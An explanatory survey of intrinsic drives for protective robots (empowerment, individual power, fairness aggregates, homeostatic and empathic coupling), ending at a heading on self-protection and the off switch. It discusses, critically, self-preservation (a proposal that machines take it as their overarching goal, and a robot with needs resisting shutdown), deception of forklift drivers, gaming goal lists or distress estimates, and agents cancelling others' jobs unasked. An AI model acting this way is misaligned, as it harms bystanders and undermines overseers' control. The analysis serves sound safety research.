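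Heitzig and Potham considered a pill that puts anyone who takes it into a permanent coma. In their example, an awake person can reach 100 goals, and a person in a coma can reach only one, staying alive. Having the pill adds at most one more goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. The 2026 account more cautiously lists the withholding of dangerous means as one of its hypotheses.

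The limit is looser for useful things. Under the same formula, the robot would hand over a tool that doubled the person's options to 200 as long as the risk of permanent incapacity stayed below about one in 20,000 per step. If a step lasts a second, that allows about one such accident for every five and a half hours of use. The limit is this loose because, with a discount of 0.99, the robot gives little weight to anything more than a few minutes away. To make it as careful as a person, designers would need a discount much closer to 1.

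The formula errs in the opposite direction when a robot is deciding whether to restrict people. With the −1/X score, a robot would permanently close off half of somebody's 1,000 places to remove a one-off 0.1 per cent risk of permanent incapacity, whereas under empowerment the risk had to be about 10 per cent. To remove a 1 per cent risk, it would close off up to 909 places, compared with 67 under empowerment. Adding up individual power over time in this way could therefore make a robot far more willing to lock doors, even though individual power gives it better reasons to open them.

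### The key and the door

Heitzig and Potham also trained a simulated robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. Only the robot could fetch the key. It did not know which square the person wanted, so its list of the person's possible goals included every open square.

Training had two phases. In the first, the program learned how the person would try to reach each possible goal. In the second, it kept this model fixed while the robot learned, by trial and error, which actions raised the person's long-term power. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times from different random starts. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way so the person could get through.

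They had the robot favour better actions without always taking the best one, because their measure probably misses something that matters and maximising it could be dangerous. At the final setting, an action with an expected score twice as bad as another's was still one thirty-second as likely to be chosen. That did no harm in this grid world, but a robot standing between a worker and a drop should make such mistakes much less often.

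In the experiment, a robot learned a useful sequence of actions from individual power alone. This does not show that individual power works better than empowerment, because opening the door also increases the number of squares the person can reach. The grid world contained nothing that could hurt anybody, so the experiment did not test protection either.

### How the two measures are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through "goal revelation", which is how much an observer can learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If there are four equally likely goals, it can be at most 2 bits. They prove that

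floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ empowerment

To get the floor, imagine an observer who guesses that whatever the person achieved is what they wanted. The more reliably people reach their goals, the more often this guess is right. An established result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information:

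B = log₂ N − h(P) − P log₂(N − 1), with P = 1 − 2^I/N

Here N is the number of goals, I is individual power, P is the highest error rate the observer could have, and h(P) is the entropy of an outcome with that probability. The formula assumes that no course of events satisfies more than one goal. The floor is zero when power is very low.

Goal revelation cannot exceed effective empowerment, because a person's goal affects the world only through their actions. Effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment by definition. (The proof uses a version of both that lets the person react along the way.)

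The table shows that the reverse does not hold. Its last two rows describe a panel with two buttons, each of which works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The floor for these rows uses ζ = 1.

| Interface | Floor (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working doors | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.70 |
| Seven useless switches | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Two correctly wired buttons | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
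| The same buttons with the wires swapped | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After somebody swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, but the person never gets it. The proof assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. With two buttons, a real person would soon learn to press the other one, but relearning the controls is much harder on a machine with fifty of them.

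A robot that raises individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation and empowerment, but raising either of those guarantees nothing about what people can achieve.

To see how often the measures favour different situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50. In each situation, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same situation had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the highest goal revelation and the highest floor in 41.8 per cent. Picking at random from 50 situations would produce a match only 2 per cent of the time, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip. Even when the top situations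 differed, they usually ranked close together. On average, the situation with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96 per cent of the others.

The measures were more likely to agree in these situations, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires. Empowerment may therefore be an acceptable stand-in when a robot chooses among ordinary situations. It is riskier when the robot designs the controls, because the robot can then create cases where the measures disagree.

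Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a version of the floor that a company could calculate from the logs of a working system. It depends on how often people get what they want and how many of the possible goals an average session satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. Suppose there are ten goals, an average session satisfies 1.5 of them, and people succeed 80 per cent of the time. The floor is then 1.51 bits. If the success rate drops to 40 per cent, the floor falls to 0.26 bits. If people never succeed, it is still 0.23 bits, because consistent failure also reveals something about what they wanted, so the company would have to check the success rate as well. It would need to know what people were trying to do to calculate either figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor for monitoring only, since a system rewarded for a high reading would learn to distort it.

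### False beliefs, wrong models and bad lists

A robot that maximises individual power may have a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each push ahead or give way. If both push, each reaches their goal one time in six. If only one pushes, that person always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in three. If both give way, each succeeds three times in four. Someone who expects the other to push does better by giving way, so the robot can get both to give way by convincing each that the other will push. In the warehouse, it might tell each of two forklift drivers that the other never stops. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its predictions, but they have not tested this. The example also covers only one encounter, while real drivers would eventually find out and stop believing the robot.

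Everything the robot calculates also depends on its model of human behaviour. If the robot underestimates people, it may take choices away from them, as it does below the 71 per cent threshold, and if it overestimates them, it may leave them without help. Suppose its model assumes that users press the right button 95 per cent of the time. It then calculates that two labelled buttons give them 0.85 bits. If the true figure is 60 per cent, they have −0.47 bits and would have been better off, by the robot's own measure, if it had just done A. *A Fair Objective* warns that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and calls for independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise prove their guarantees for the modelled person, so the guarantees apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

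The list of goals may be the hardest part to get right. It gives individual power an advantage over empowerment for protection, because "finish the shift without a burn" can be a goal, whereas empowerment is unaffected by a burn that leaves the worker able to move. But every goal counts equally, so the value of avoiding the burn depends on how somebody wrote the list. A burn lowers the worker's power by 0.05 bits if the list contains 30 shelves to reach and one goal of staying unburned, but by 1 bit if it contains each shelf twice, once with and once without the condition of staying unburned.

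*A Fair Objective* discusses a variant that needs no list of goals because it counts every possible state of the world as a goal. In the room with the seven switches, every setting of the board would then be a goal. With a discount close to 1, the switches would give the person about 6 bits and the doors 2.32, so the robot would again keep the doors shut. The original objection therefore applies to individual power unless the list leaves out things that don't matter to people.

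Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list of goals from what language models have learned about general human goals. Designers could also give more weight to likelier goals, but the robot would then need some idea of what people want, which the method was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of goals. If it could influence the list, it could raise its score without helping anybody by adding goals that people reach anyway.

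## When several people share the space

Except for the robot in the crowd, every robot described so far had one person to look after. Warehouses and hospitals have many people, and an action that helps one of them can trap another.

Suppose a crate blocks one side of the aisle where the worker is standing, and a cleaner is at the closed end of the next aisle. Only the robot can move the crate. Within two steps, the worker and the cleaner can each reach three squares, so each has 1.58 bits of empowerment. The robot pushes the crate out of the worker's aisle and leaves it beside the cleaner. The worker can now reach five squares (2.32 bits), but the cleaner can only stay put (0 bits) and couldn't escape if a fire started. A robot that scores only the worker's empowerment has no reason to look for a better spot, because every place out of the worker's way gives the same score.

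### Measuring what a bystander loses

The cleaner is a bystander, a person whom the robot affects but does not serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as a loss of effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states. They compare the trained robot with a reference robot in the same place:

D = J(reference robot) − J(trained robot)

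where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The trained robot disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

Whether a robot counts as disempowering someone depends on the robot it is compared with. Yang and colleagues chose one that acts at random, which will sometimes free a trapped person by accident. A trained robot that leaves the same person trapped can therefore count as disempowering them, even though it has done no more harm than a robot that is switched off.

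They also prove a condition under which a bystander must end up worse off. An action counts as a trade-off if, compared with the reference robot, it improves the user's prospects and reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least a certain amount. The bystander loses overall if that amount, multiplied by the number of extra trade-offs the trained robot makes, is larger than anything the bystander could gain from the rest of the robot's behaviour. For instance, ten extra trade-offs at 0.2 bits each add up to a loss of 2 bits, which outweighs gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere.

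This is mostly a way to keep track of such trade-offs, and it can't predict how often a robot will make them. It does show that the floor plan alone doesn't determine whether a robot causes harm, since a doorway that could be blocked is a problem only if the robot keeps blocking it.

### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues tested how often bystanders lose out by generating 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a 5-by-5 grid, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and a robot. The two people took the shortest route to their own goals and could not walk through boxes. Whenever one of them reached a goal, a new one appeared somewhere else. The researchers placed boxes next to the user so that the robot had something to fix.

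The study tested four sets of robot abilities, each in 100 of the 400 layouts. In each layout, one version of the robot learned to raise the user's empowerment over a three-step horizon, and another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal, although the paper's appendix says this second robot could observe the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

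| What the robot could do | Raised the user's empowerment | Served the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without a body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper presents these rates as evidence that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. But the definition counts any loss, however small. A robot that helped the bystander as often as it harmed them would also cause a loss in about half the layouts, and most of the figures are close to that. The 96 per cent is far above half, while the 31 and 27 per cent are below it, so most of the bystanders in those two cases were no worse off than they would have been around a random robot.

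The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the robot was most capable. More ability sometimes meant less harm. Among robots that raised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent once the robot could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a robot has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to hurt the bystander.

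They then looked at the layouts with the largest losses. In one, the robot could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened only when it was raising the user's empowerment. A robot that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run. In a third layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the robot left the box there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. The robot that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

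Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why freezing affected the two objectives so differently. For a robot serving the user's goal, the bystander's movements are noise that interferes with the user, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The other robot computes the user's empowerment by simulating everyone else as moving at random, so it already accounts for a wandering bystander and gains little by freezing one.

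If they are right, the 27 per cent figure depends on a shortcut in the calculation. A bystander who may or may not step aside lowers the user's score, just as an unpredictable person lowered the grid robot's score. A robot that made more accurate predictions could therefore raise the user's score by freezing the bystander somewhere out of the way. The random robot used as the reference will also sometimes use its freeze action, which makes the trained robot look better by comparison.

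None of these rates can be applied to a real building, because the grids had 25 squares and the simulated people never adapted to the robot. A real bystander would shout at it or climb over the box, though someone in a wheelchair or a hospital bed might be unable to do either.

### Adding everyone's empowerment together

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the robot maximises the sum of the worker's and the bystander's scores. In the crate example, the total is 3.17 bits before the robot does anything and 2.32 bits with the crate beside the cleaner, so the robot would leave the crate where it was rather than put it there. If it can move the crate to a spot that bothers nobody, the total is 3.91 bits, and the worker gets just as much help.

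Yang and colleagues credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), in which simulated agents earned higher average returns when their reward included empowerment. Those agents were working together, but a user and a bystander may want incompatible things. The robot that van der Heiden and colleagues trained for crowds is a closer precedent because it considered the empowerment of everyone around it. However, it had its own destination and no user to favour.

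Yang and colleagues tested the joint objective on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. A robot that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. That rate is far higher than in the main experiment, so these figures depend heavily on the layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached significantly more goals and the user significantly fewer.

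That drawback is hard to avoid when two people need the same space. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The robot would also have to know what every bystander can do, which becomes less realistic as more people enter.

A plain sum is also flawed because a large enough gain for one person can outweigh trapping another. Suppose the only place for the crate is beside the cleaner, where it would trap them. The robot will leave it there if this lets the worker reach ten squares instead of three, because 3.32 bits for the worker and none for the cleaner add up to more than 1.58 bits each.

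Each person could instead have their own robot, and the nearest evidence on this arrangement comes from software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one language-model agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while a team of such agents achieved 30 per cent, even though they could message each other. Agents running on some other models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Adding a team lead with no user of its own improved the results. These agents followed requests rather than drives, but robots that each served one person would similarly compete for aisles and doorways.

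### Protecting whoever has least

Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's scores in a way that favours those with the least power. They start from each person's individual power, I, which depends on how many possible goals the person can reach and how reliably. The aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. When ξ is 1, the sum is easy to work out by hand, because somebody who can reliably reach n goals adds 1/n to it.

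| Person A | Person B | Sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 goals (1 bit) | 2 goals (1 bit) | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 |
| 8 goals (3 bits) | 1 goal (0 bits) | 1/8 + 1 = 1.125 | −0.17 |
| A million goals (about 20 bits) | 1 goal (0 bits) | just over 1 | just under 0 |

Adding the bits would favour the second row over the first, 3 bits to 2. Under the aggregate, no gain for person A can make up for person B losing their last choice between two goals. If every reachable square in the crate example is a goal, the robot will never put the crate beside the cleaner, however much room this gives the worker.

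Like the formula for individual power, this one follows from a list of axioms. For example, everybody counts equally, and adding a person with unlimited power makes no difference. The decisive axiom can be either that the aggregate rises when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, or that some losses are too serious for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for. The second option shows most clearly why the formula has the form it does, because if one person's contribution could grow without limit, a big enough gain would justify any loss. Each contribution therefore needs a ceiling.

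This protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who can reach two goals each, the sum is 1.5. If taking away one person's last choice lets the other two reach five goals each, the sum falls to 1.4, so the robot would do it. To rule this out when k other people could gain, designers need a ξ of at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand people. With ξ that high, the aggregate depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

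Among people who have plenty of options, the trade-offs are much milder. Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ at 1, the robot may take one option from somebody if another person with equally many gains at least two, or if a person with twice as many gains at least five. (This holds once the numbers are large enough, such as 20 options and 40.)

The robot may hold back people who already have a lot. Suppose one person can reach 1,024 goals and another can reach four. The robot would cut the first person down to 20 goals if this let the second reach five. Few people would accept that from a robot, especially one they had paid for, and the formula gives the owner no extra weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

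They expect the robot to split resources equally in most cases, except when a resource is useless if divided. If two people each need a full battery to run a wheelchair and there is only enough charge for one battery, giving it all to one person leaves the aggregate higher than stranding both.

*A Fair Objective* also suggests using the aggregate as a limit rather than a goal. The robot would serve its user, but only through actions that it does not expect to reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. This fits the idea of a personal robot better, though a bystander could still lose a lot. If the user can reach two goals and the bystander ten, the limit would allow the robot to permanently cut the bystander to three as long as the user gets four. There may also be situations where no action satisfies the limit.

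All of this is theory so far. Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door experiment included only one person, so it didn't test the sum over people. The guarantees that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove for individual power also cover only one person.

Another unsettled question is who belongs in the sum. *A Fair Objective* expects difficulties over who counts as human and over changes in the population, and leaves them open. These difficulties could be serious. Three people who can each reach eight goals have an aggregate power of 1.42 bits. If one of them dies and stays on the robot's list with 0 bits, the aggregate falls to −0.32 bits. If the robot's software deletes the dead person, the aggregate rises to 2 bits, and the robot has gained from the death. The aggregate would also rise whenever somebody walked out of range of the sensors, so a robot that tracked people in this way would have a reason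 to drive them out of the building.

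## Bodily needs and shared distress as a protective drive

Human empowerment and individual power measure what a person can do, not how the person feels. Some researchers start with discomfort instead, and propose giving a robot bodily needs of its own and then counting a partner's distress among them.

### Needs as a source of reward

Animals stay alive by homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as body temperature close to the values they need. A robot can do the same with its battery charge or the temperature of its motors. Its homeostatic drive, D, is a number that grows as these variables move away from their set points. The robot's reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

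r(t+1) = β × [D(t) − D(t+1)]

where β only sets the scale.

If the set point is a full battery and D is the square of the missing fraction, D is 0.25 at half charge and 0.04 at 80 per cent. With β at 1, the robot receives a reward of 0.21 for recharging from half to 80 per cent and loses the same amount when the charge falls back to half. It therefore gains nothing by draining its battery to refill it, though it might gain if designers rewarded only recharging.

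A homeostatic robot has a reason to recharge as soon as its battery level drops, unlike a robot that seeks empowerment over a few steps. But someone must choose which variables it regulates and their set points, so the drive is intrinsic only in the looser sense.

So far the robot has no reason to help anyone else. Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

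With w at 0.5, the partner's distress counts half as much as the robot's. If we put this sum into the reward formula, the robot receives its own reward plus w times the reward its partner would receive, so coupling is arithmetically the same as rewarding the robot for its partner's relief. Unlike an ordinary reward, coupling covers anything that upsets the partner's balance, so designers don't have to list the causes.

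### From vulnerable machines to artificial pain

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its overarching goal, as living things do. They wanted to build it from soft materials full of sensors, so that it could suffer damage and detect it. They suspected that such a robot would find its own ways to handle dangers it had not been programmed for.

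A robot that protects itself might do so at people's expense. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes two proposed rules for preventing this, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and reports their proponents' hope that "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" would make a robot behave ethically. This was a proposal, presented without a robot that implemented it.

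Man and Damasio's next system was a neural network with no body. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes how the network sorts images of handwritten digits, which can themselves speed up or slow down its learning. This made the network better at adapting when the correct labels changed over time, and the advantage was largest when they changed fastest. The result suggests that having something at stake can help a machine adapt, but the experiment didn't involve anyone else's needs.

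In 2023, Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the argument to empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. They worried that a robot with only cognitive empathy would resemble a sociopath, who can recognize other people's pain but isn't bothered by it. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio describes the alternative as a machine that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

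Crable also describes one way to build it, in which designers pick internal variables to represent the machine's health and undesired actions disturb them. Damasio has a US patent on the idea, though such machines may not exist for some time. In this design, "health" looks like a reward under another name, because the designers would again have to decide in advance which actions are undesired. Coupling the robot to a partner's actual state avoids the need to decide this in advance.

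Minoru Asada (2019), a roboticist at Osaka University, hypothesizes in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* that pain could lead a robot to develop morality. Engineers would first give the robot a nervous system for pain. The robot would then develop an artificial version of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another act in the same way. With these, the robot would come to feel other people's pain, learn to relieve it, and so acquire a simple morality. Asada suggests that this could satisfy Asimov's First Law.

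The working part was a touch sensor made of silicone rubber, with a magnetic marker inside and four printed coils underneath. It could distinguish a finger's rub from a hammer blow by the sharpness of the signal. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* reports that by 2020 the team could convert such signals into facial expressions on Affetto, a robot child's head. Damasio commented that this let a machine communicate but was not an internal feeling. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada offers no empirical evidence that a robot would feel pain or become aware of others' pain. Asada himself calls the last stage, the generation of moral behaviour, "a story of fantasy" for now.

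A robot can have a protective drive without feeling pain, because the drive only needs a variable that affects what the robot does. Some researchers oppose trying to build machines that can feel. *Artificial consciousness*, a review, mentions a proposal for a moratorium on such work until 2050 because a conscious machine might suffer.

Physical robots already have such variables, but they track the robot's own injuries. In 2016, Kuehn and Haddadin designed reflexes that pull a robot arm away from damaging contact. Kennedy (2016) reports for NPR that Kuehn thinks avoiding its own pain would also keep a robot from colliding with people. That holds only where the same contact hurts both the robot and the person, but a steel arm can break a person's finger without being damaged. A more recent electronic skin, which BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* describes, turns stronger pressure into faster electrical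 pulses and can trigger a reflex without waiting for the robot's central processor.

Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, define pain more generally. Their robot predicts each sensor's reading after a movement, and any mismatch counts as injury. A network then links the injury to whatever was in the camera's view at the time, so that the robot can avoid the same object later. They tested both abilities on a Nao, a small humanoid. Under this definition, a person taking hold of the robot's arm might also count as an injury.

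Feng and Zeng tested the step from a robot's own pain to another's only in simulation. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022), an agent experienced artificial pain while perceiving its own outward reaction, which strengthened the connection between the two. When it later perceived the same reaction in a companion, its pain network became active, and it went to rescue the companion in a grid world. A separate group of simulated neurons, active only during the agent's own reactions, let it distinguish its own pain from its companion's.

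### One meal, two hungry agents

The clearest test of coupling uses hunger rather than pain. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) bases its simplest environment on experiments in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with a monkey that had none.

Two agents each have an energy level that is either High or Low. At every step, a High level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. One agent, the possessor, can either eat the food, which sets its own energy to High, or pass it, which sets its partner's energy to High. The partner cannot act. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

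The drive is D = −ln P, where P measures how desirable a state is and equals 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. D is 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, a difference of 2.94. With w at 0.5, the partner's hunger adds half of that difference, or 1.47. The table gives the expected change in the shared drive over one step, so a lower number is better.

| Possessor | Partner | Eat | Pass | Better choice |
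|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.15 | +0.29 | Eat |
| High | Low | 0 | −1.18 | Pass |
| Low | High | −2.80 | 0 | Eat |
| Low | Low | −2.94 | −1.47 | Eat |

In the second row, passing food lowers the shared drive by 1.47. Because the possessor has not eaten, it also runs a 10 per cent risk of a rise of 2.94, which is an average rise of 0.29. The reduction is far larger than this average rise, so it passes the food. In the last row, it feeds itself first, because its own hunger counts double and it can feed its partner on the next turn.

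These choices depend on w. By the same arithmetic, a well-fed possessor helps a hungry partner only if w is above 0.1, and a hungry possessor puts its hungry partner first only if w is above 1. Without coupling, passing is never worthwhile because it puts the possessor's own energy at risk and gains it nothing, as Yoshida and Man (2024) had pointed out in an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*.

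They trained possessors under four conditions, 20 times each. In the first, the possessor had no information about the partner. The "cognitive" possessor could see the partner's energy level, but its drive did not include that level. The "affective" possessor had a drive coupled to the partner's energy level but could not see it. The "full" possessor could see the level and had the coupled drive.

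Neither of the uncoupled possessors learned to help, and their episodes stayed short. Both coupled possessors kept the pair alive for long episodes. The affective one fed its partner often, hungry or not, which makes sense because it couldn't see whether the partner needed food. If it looks one step ahead and knows only when it last passed food, its best choice under the formula is to pass food every third turn. The full possessor aimed its help much better, passing food more often when the partner was Low.

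The failure of cognitive empathy follows closely from the experiment's set-up, so it is weak evidence about minds in general. The cognitive possessor's reward did not depend on its partner, so learning about the partner's hunger could not make sharing more rewarding. Seeing people's needs might be enough if they rewarded a helpful robot or punished a careless one. The experiment does show that a learning agent can develop sensible sharing from one added reward term, without any instruction to share.

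### Fetching food and reviving a partner

In Yoshida and Man's next experiment, the partner was trapped at the left end of a five-square corridor and the food was at the right end. The possessor had to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy was now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It fell by 0.003 at each step and rose by 0.1 with each meal. The drive was the square of the energy level, so both hunger and overeating raised it.

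Squaring makes the agent respond to how serious a need is. Suppose the possessor is at −0.2 and its partner at −0.6. If the possessor eats, the shared drive falls by 0.030. If the partner eats, it falls by 0.055, even though the partner's need has only half the weight (w = 0.5). At this weight, the partner eating reduces the drive more whenever its deficit is more than roughly twice the possessor's, so a mildly hungry agent will now give its food to a starving one. This is closer to what people would want from a protective robot than the strict self-first rule in the simpler game.

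The third world was an open field where both agents could move, gather food and share it. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it. While both agents could move, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that dropped its energy straight to −0.7. The agent then had about 300 steps before its energy reached −1 and the episode ended. In one recorded run, an agent collected a food pellet, carried it to its stranded partner and got the partner moving again.

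In both worlds, the agents learned to help each other with coupling but not without it, even when they could see each other's energy. The field most closely resembles an emergency, but its accidents happened at random and no agent could cause or prevent them, so the experiment tested rescue but not protection.

### Reading distress from the outside

In these first experiments, the simulation fed the partner's internal state straight into the possessor's drive. Real robots have to work from what they can observe, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward "expression" made of five numbers. A fixed random network produced the expression from the agent's energy level, and both agents had the same network. The possessor learned to read expressions in three steps:

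1. It recorded its own expressions together with its own energy levels.
2. It trained a decoder to work backwards from expression to energy, by minimising the squared error on its own data.
3. It applied the decoder to its partner's expression, squared the estimated energy to get the partner's drive, and added half of this to its own.

The table shows the mean number of steps the pair survived in the corridor over 20 trials, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For comparison, a partner that starts at its set point and never eats survives about 333 steps.

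| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling, sees the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, sees the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Without coupling, the partner lived about as long as it would have without being fed. The pair lasted six to eight times as long when they had both coupling and a trained decoder.

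In the right-hand column, coupled agents kept their partners alive for well over 1,000 steps on average, even though their untrained decoder turned expressions into meaningless numbers. The wide intervals imply that some runs went very well and others failed. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help, and they saw no such effect in the food-sharing game. They suspect that it has to do with energy being a continuous variable. Whatever the cause, an agent that helps its partner does not necessarily understand the partner's condition.

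### Cutting the connection

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the comparison with a controller that does not learn, so that every step of the calculation can be inspected. The agent plans ahead and scores each plan only by its own predicted internal state. A partner's distress affects the score only if it enters that state, weighted by λ, which plays the same role as w.

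In a one-step game, the possessor started with an energy level of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The possessor ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it when λ was higher. Eating left the possessor at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while passing left them at 0.54 and 0.44.

The second game took place in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. A coupled agent delivered the food at step 9 of 18. The partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the agent with 0.605 instead of 0.745. Sanyal let the episode continue even if the partner died, so the agent couldn't be helping just to prolong the game.

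Sanyal then tested the coupling in three ways. A sham change, which left the connection intact, made no difference. The agent stopped helping in both games when the coupling was switched off, and also when it was given a wrong value for its partner's energy. Since planning and available actions stayed the same, the help must have depended on the coupling and on a correct signal. The wrong signal did more damage here than the untrained decoder did in Yoshida and Man's corridor, where the agents could adjust to the decoder as they learned.

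Whether coupling led to rescue also depended on metabolic load. When Sanyal set living and moving to use little energy, the agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards. At medium and high load, where energy ran down faster, it never helped, even with λ at 1. Rescue required only that the partner's energy rise above its starting value.

The weight at which a well-fed agent starts to share varies between settings. It is 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's simplest game, 0.91 in Sanyal's one-step game, and 0.25 or less in the easy version of the corridor. Designers therefore could not expect a weight taken from a laboratory test to produce the same behaviour in a hospital.

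Sanyal's 64 repetitions of each condition gave identical results because nothing in the games was random, so they add no statistical evidence. Sanyal also concedes that observation without coupling had to fail, because this controller has no other way for the partner's state to affect the agent's score. The paper identifies coupling as the component that produces the behavior and makes no claim about empathy or consciousness.

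### From hungry agents to injured people

The decoder worked because both agents had the same body and expressed hunger in the same way. A robot and a person have neither in common. A robot cannot learn what thirst looks like from running low on charge, and if its gripper can hold a hot pan all day, it has no reason from its own experience to expect that the pan will hurt a cook. Designers could instead train the robot on recordings of people in distress, but it would then depend on labels that somebody else had attached to faces and voices. Feng and colleagues criticise this approach for treating the outward signs of an emotion as the emotion itself.

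People also hide, exaggerate and fake distress, whereas the agents in these simulations could not mask or invent an expression. A worker knocked unconscious needs help but has a calm face. A robot that responds to groaning would neglect a patient who hides pain in favour of one who exaggerates it, and a thief could lure it away from a door by pretending to be hurt.

The drive depends on the robot's estimate of its partner's distress, so the robot can reduce the drive by changing that estimate. If the robot assigns zero distress to a person it cannot see, leaving the room reduces the drive as effectively as helping and takes less effort. The simulations ruled this out because the partner's state or expression was always available and the robot could not look away.

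Even an accurate reading of a person's distress may come too late. The worker walking backwards towards the edge of the loading dock is comfortable until the fall. A learning robot could discover that such moments tend to end badly, but only if its training included falls or good enough simulations of them. Without that training, it would respond only after the worker had broken a leg. Human empowerment gives a robot a reason to prevent the fall, so the two drives might complement each other, though none of these experiments combines them.

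Relieving pain does not necessarily treat the injury causing it. In Asada's design, the robot learns to rub a sore spot because rubbing dampens the pain signal, as it does in people. A robot that learned to relieve a worker's pain in the same way might massage a fractured ankle. If it considered only immediate pain, it might also stop a nurse from giving an injection.

A coupled robot may also put its own needs before a person's. In the food-sharing game with w at 0.5, a depleted agent ate before it helped, which did little harm because its partner could wait a turn. A person who is bleeding may not be able to wait while the robot recharges. Raising w would change the order, but designers would first have to decide how much missing charge is equivalent to how much pain, which the formula doesn't specify.

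In all the experiments on sharing food or rescuing companions, both the helper and the one it helped were simulated. The physical robots with artificial pain protected only themselves. A robot with needs of its own also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

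## Robots that protect themselves and the off switch

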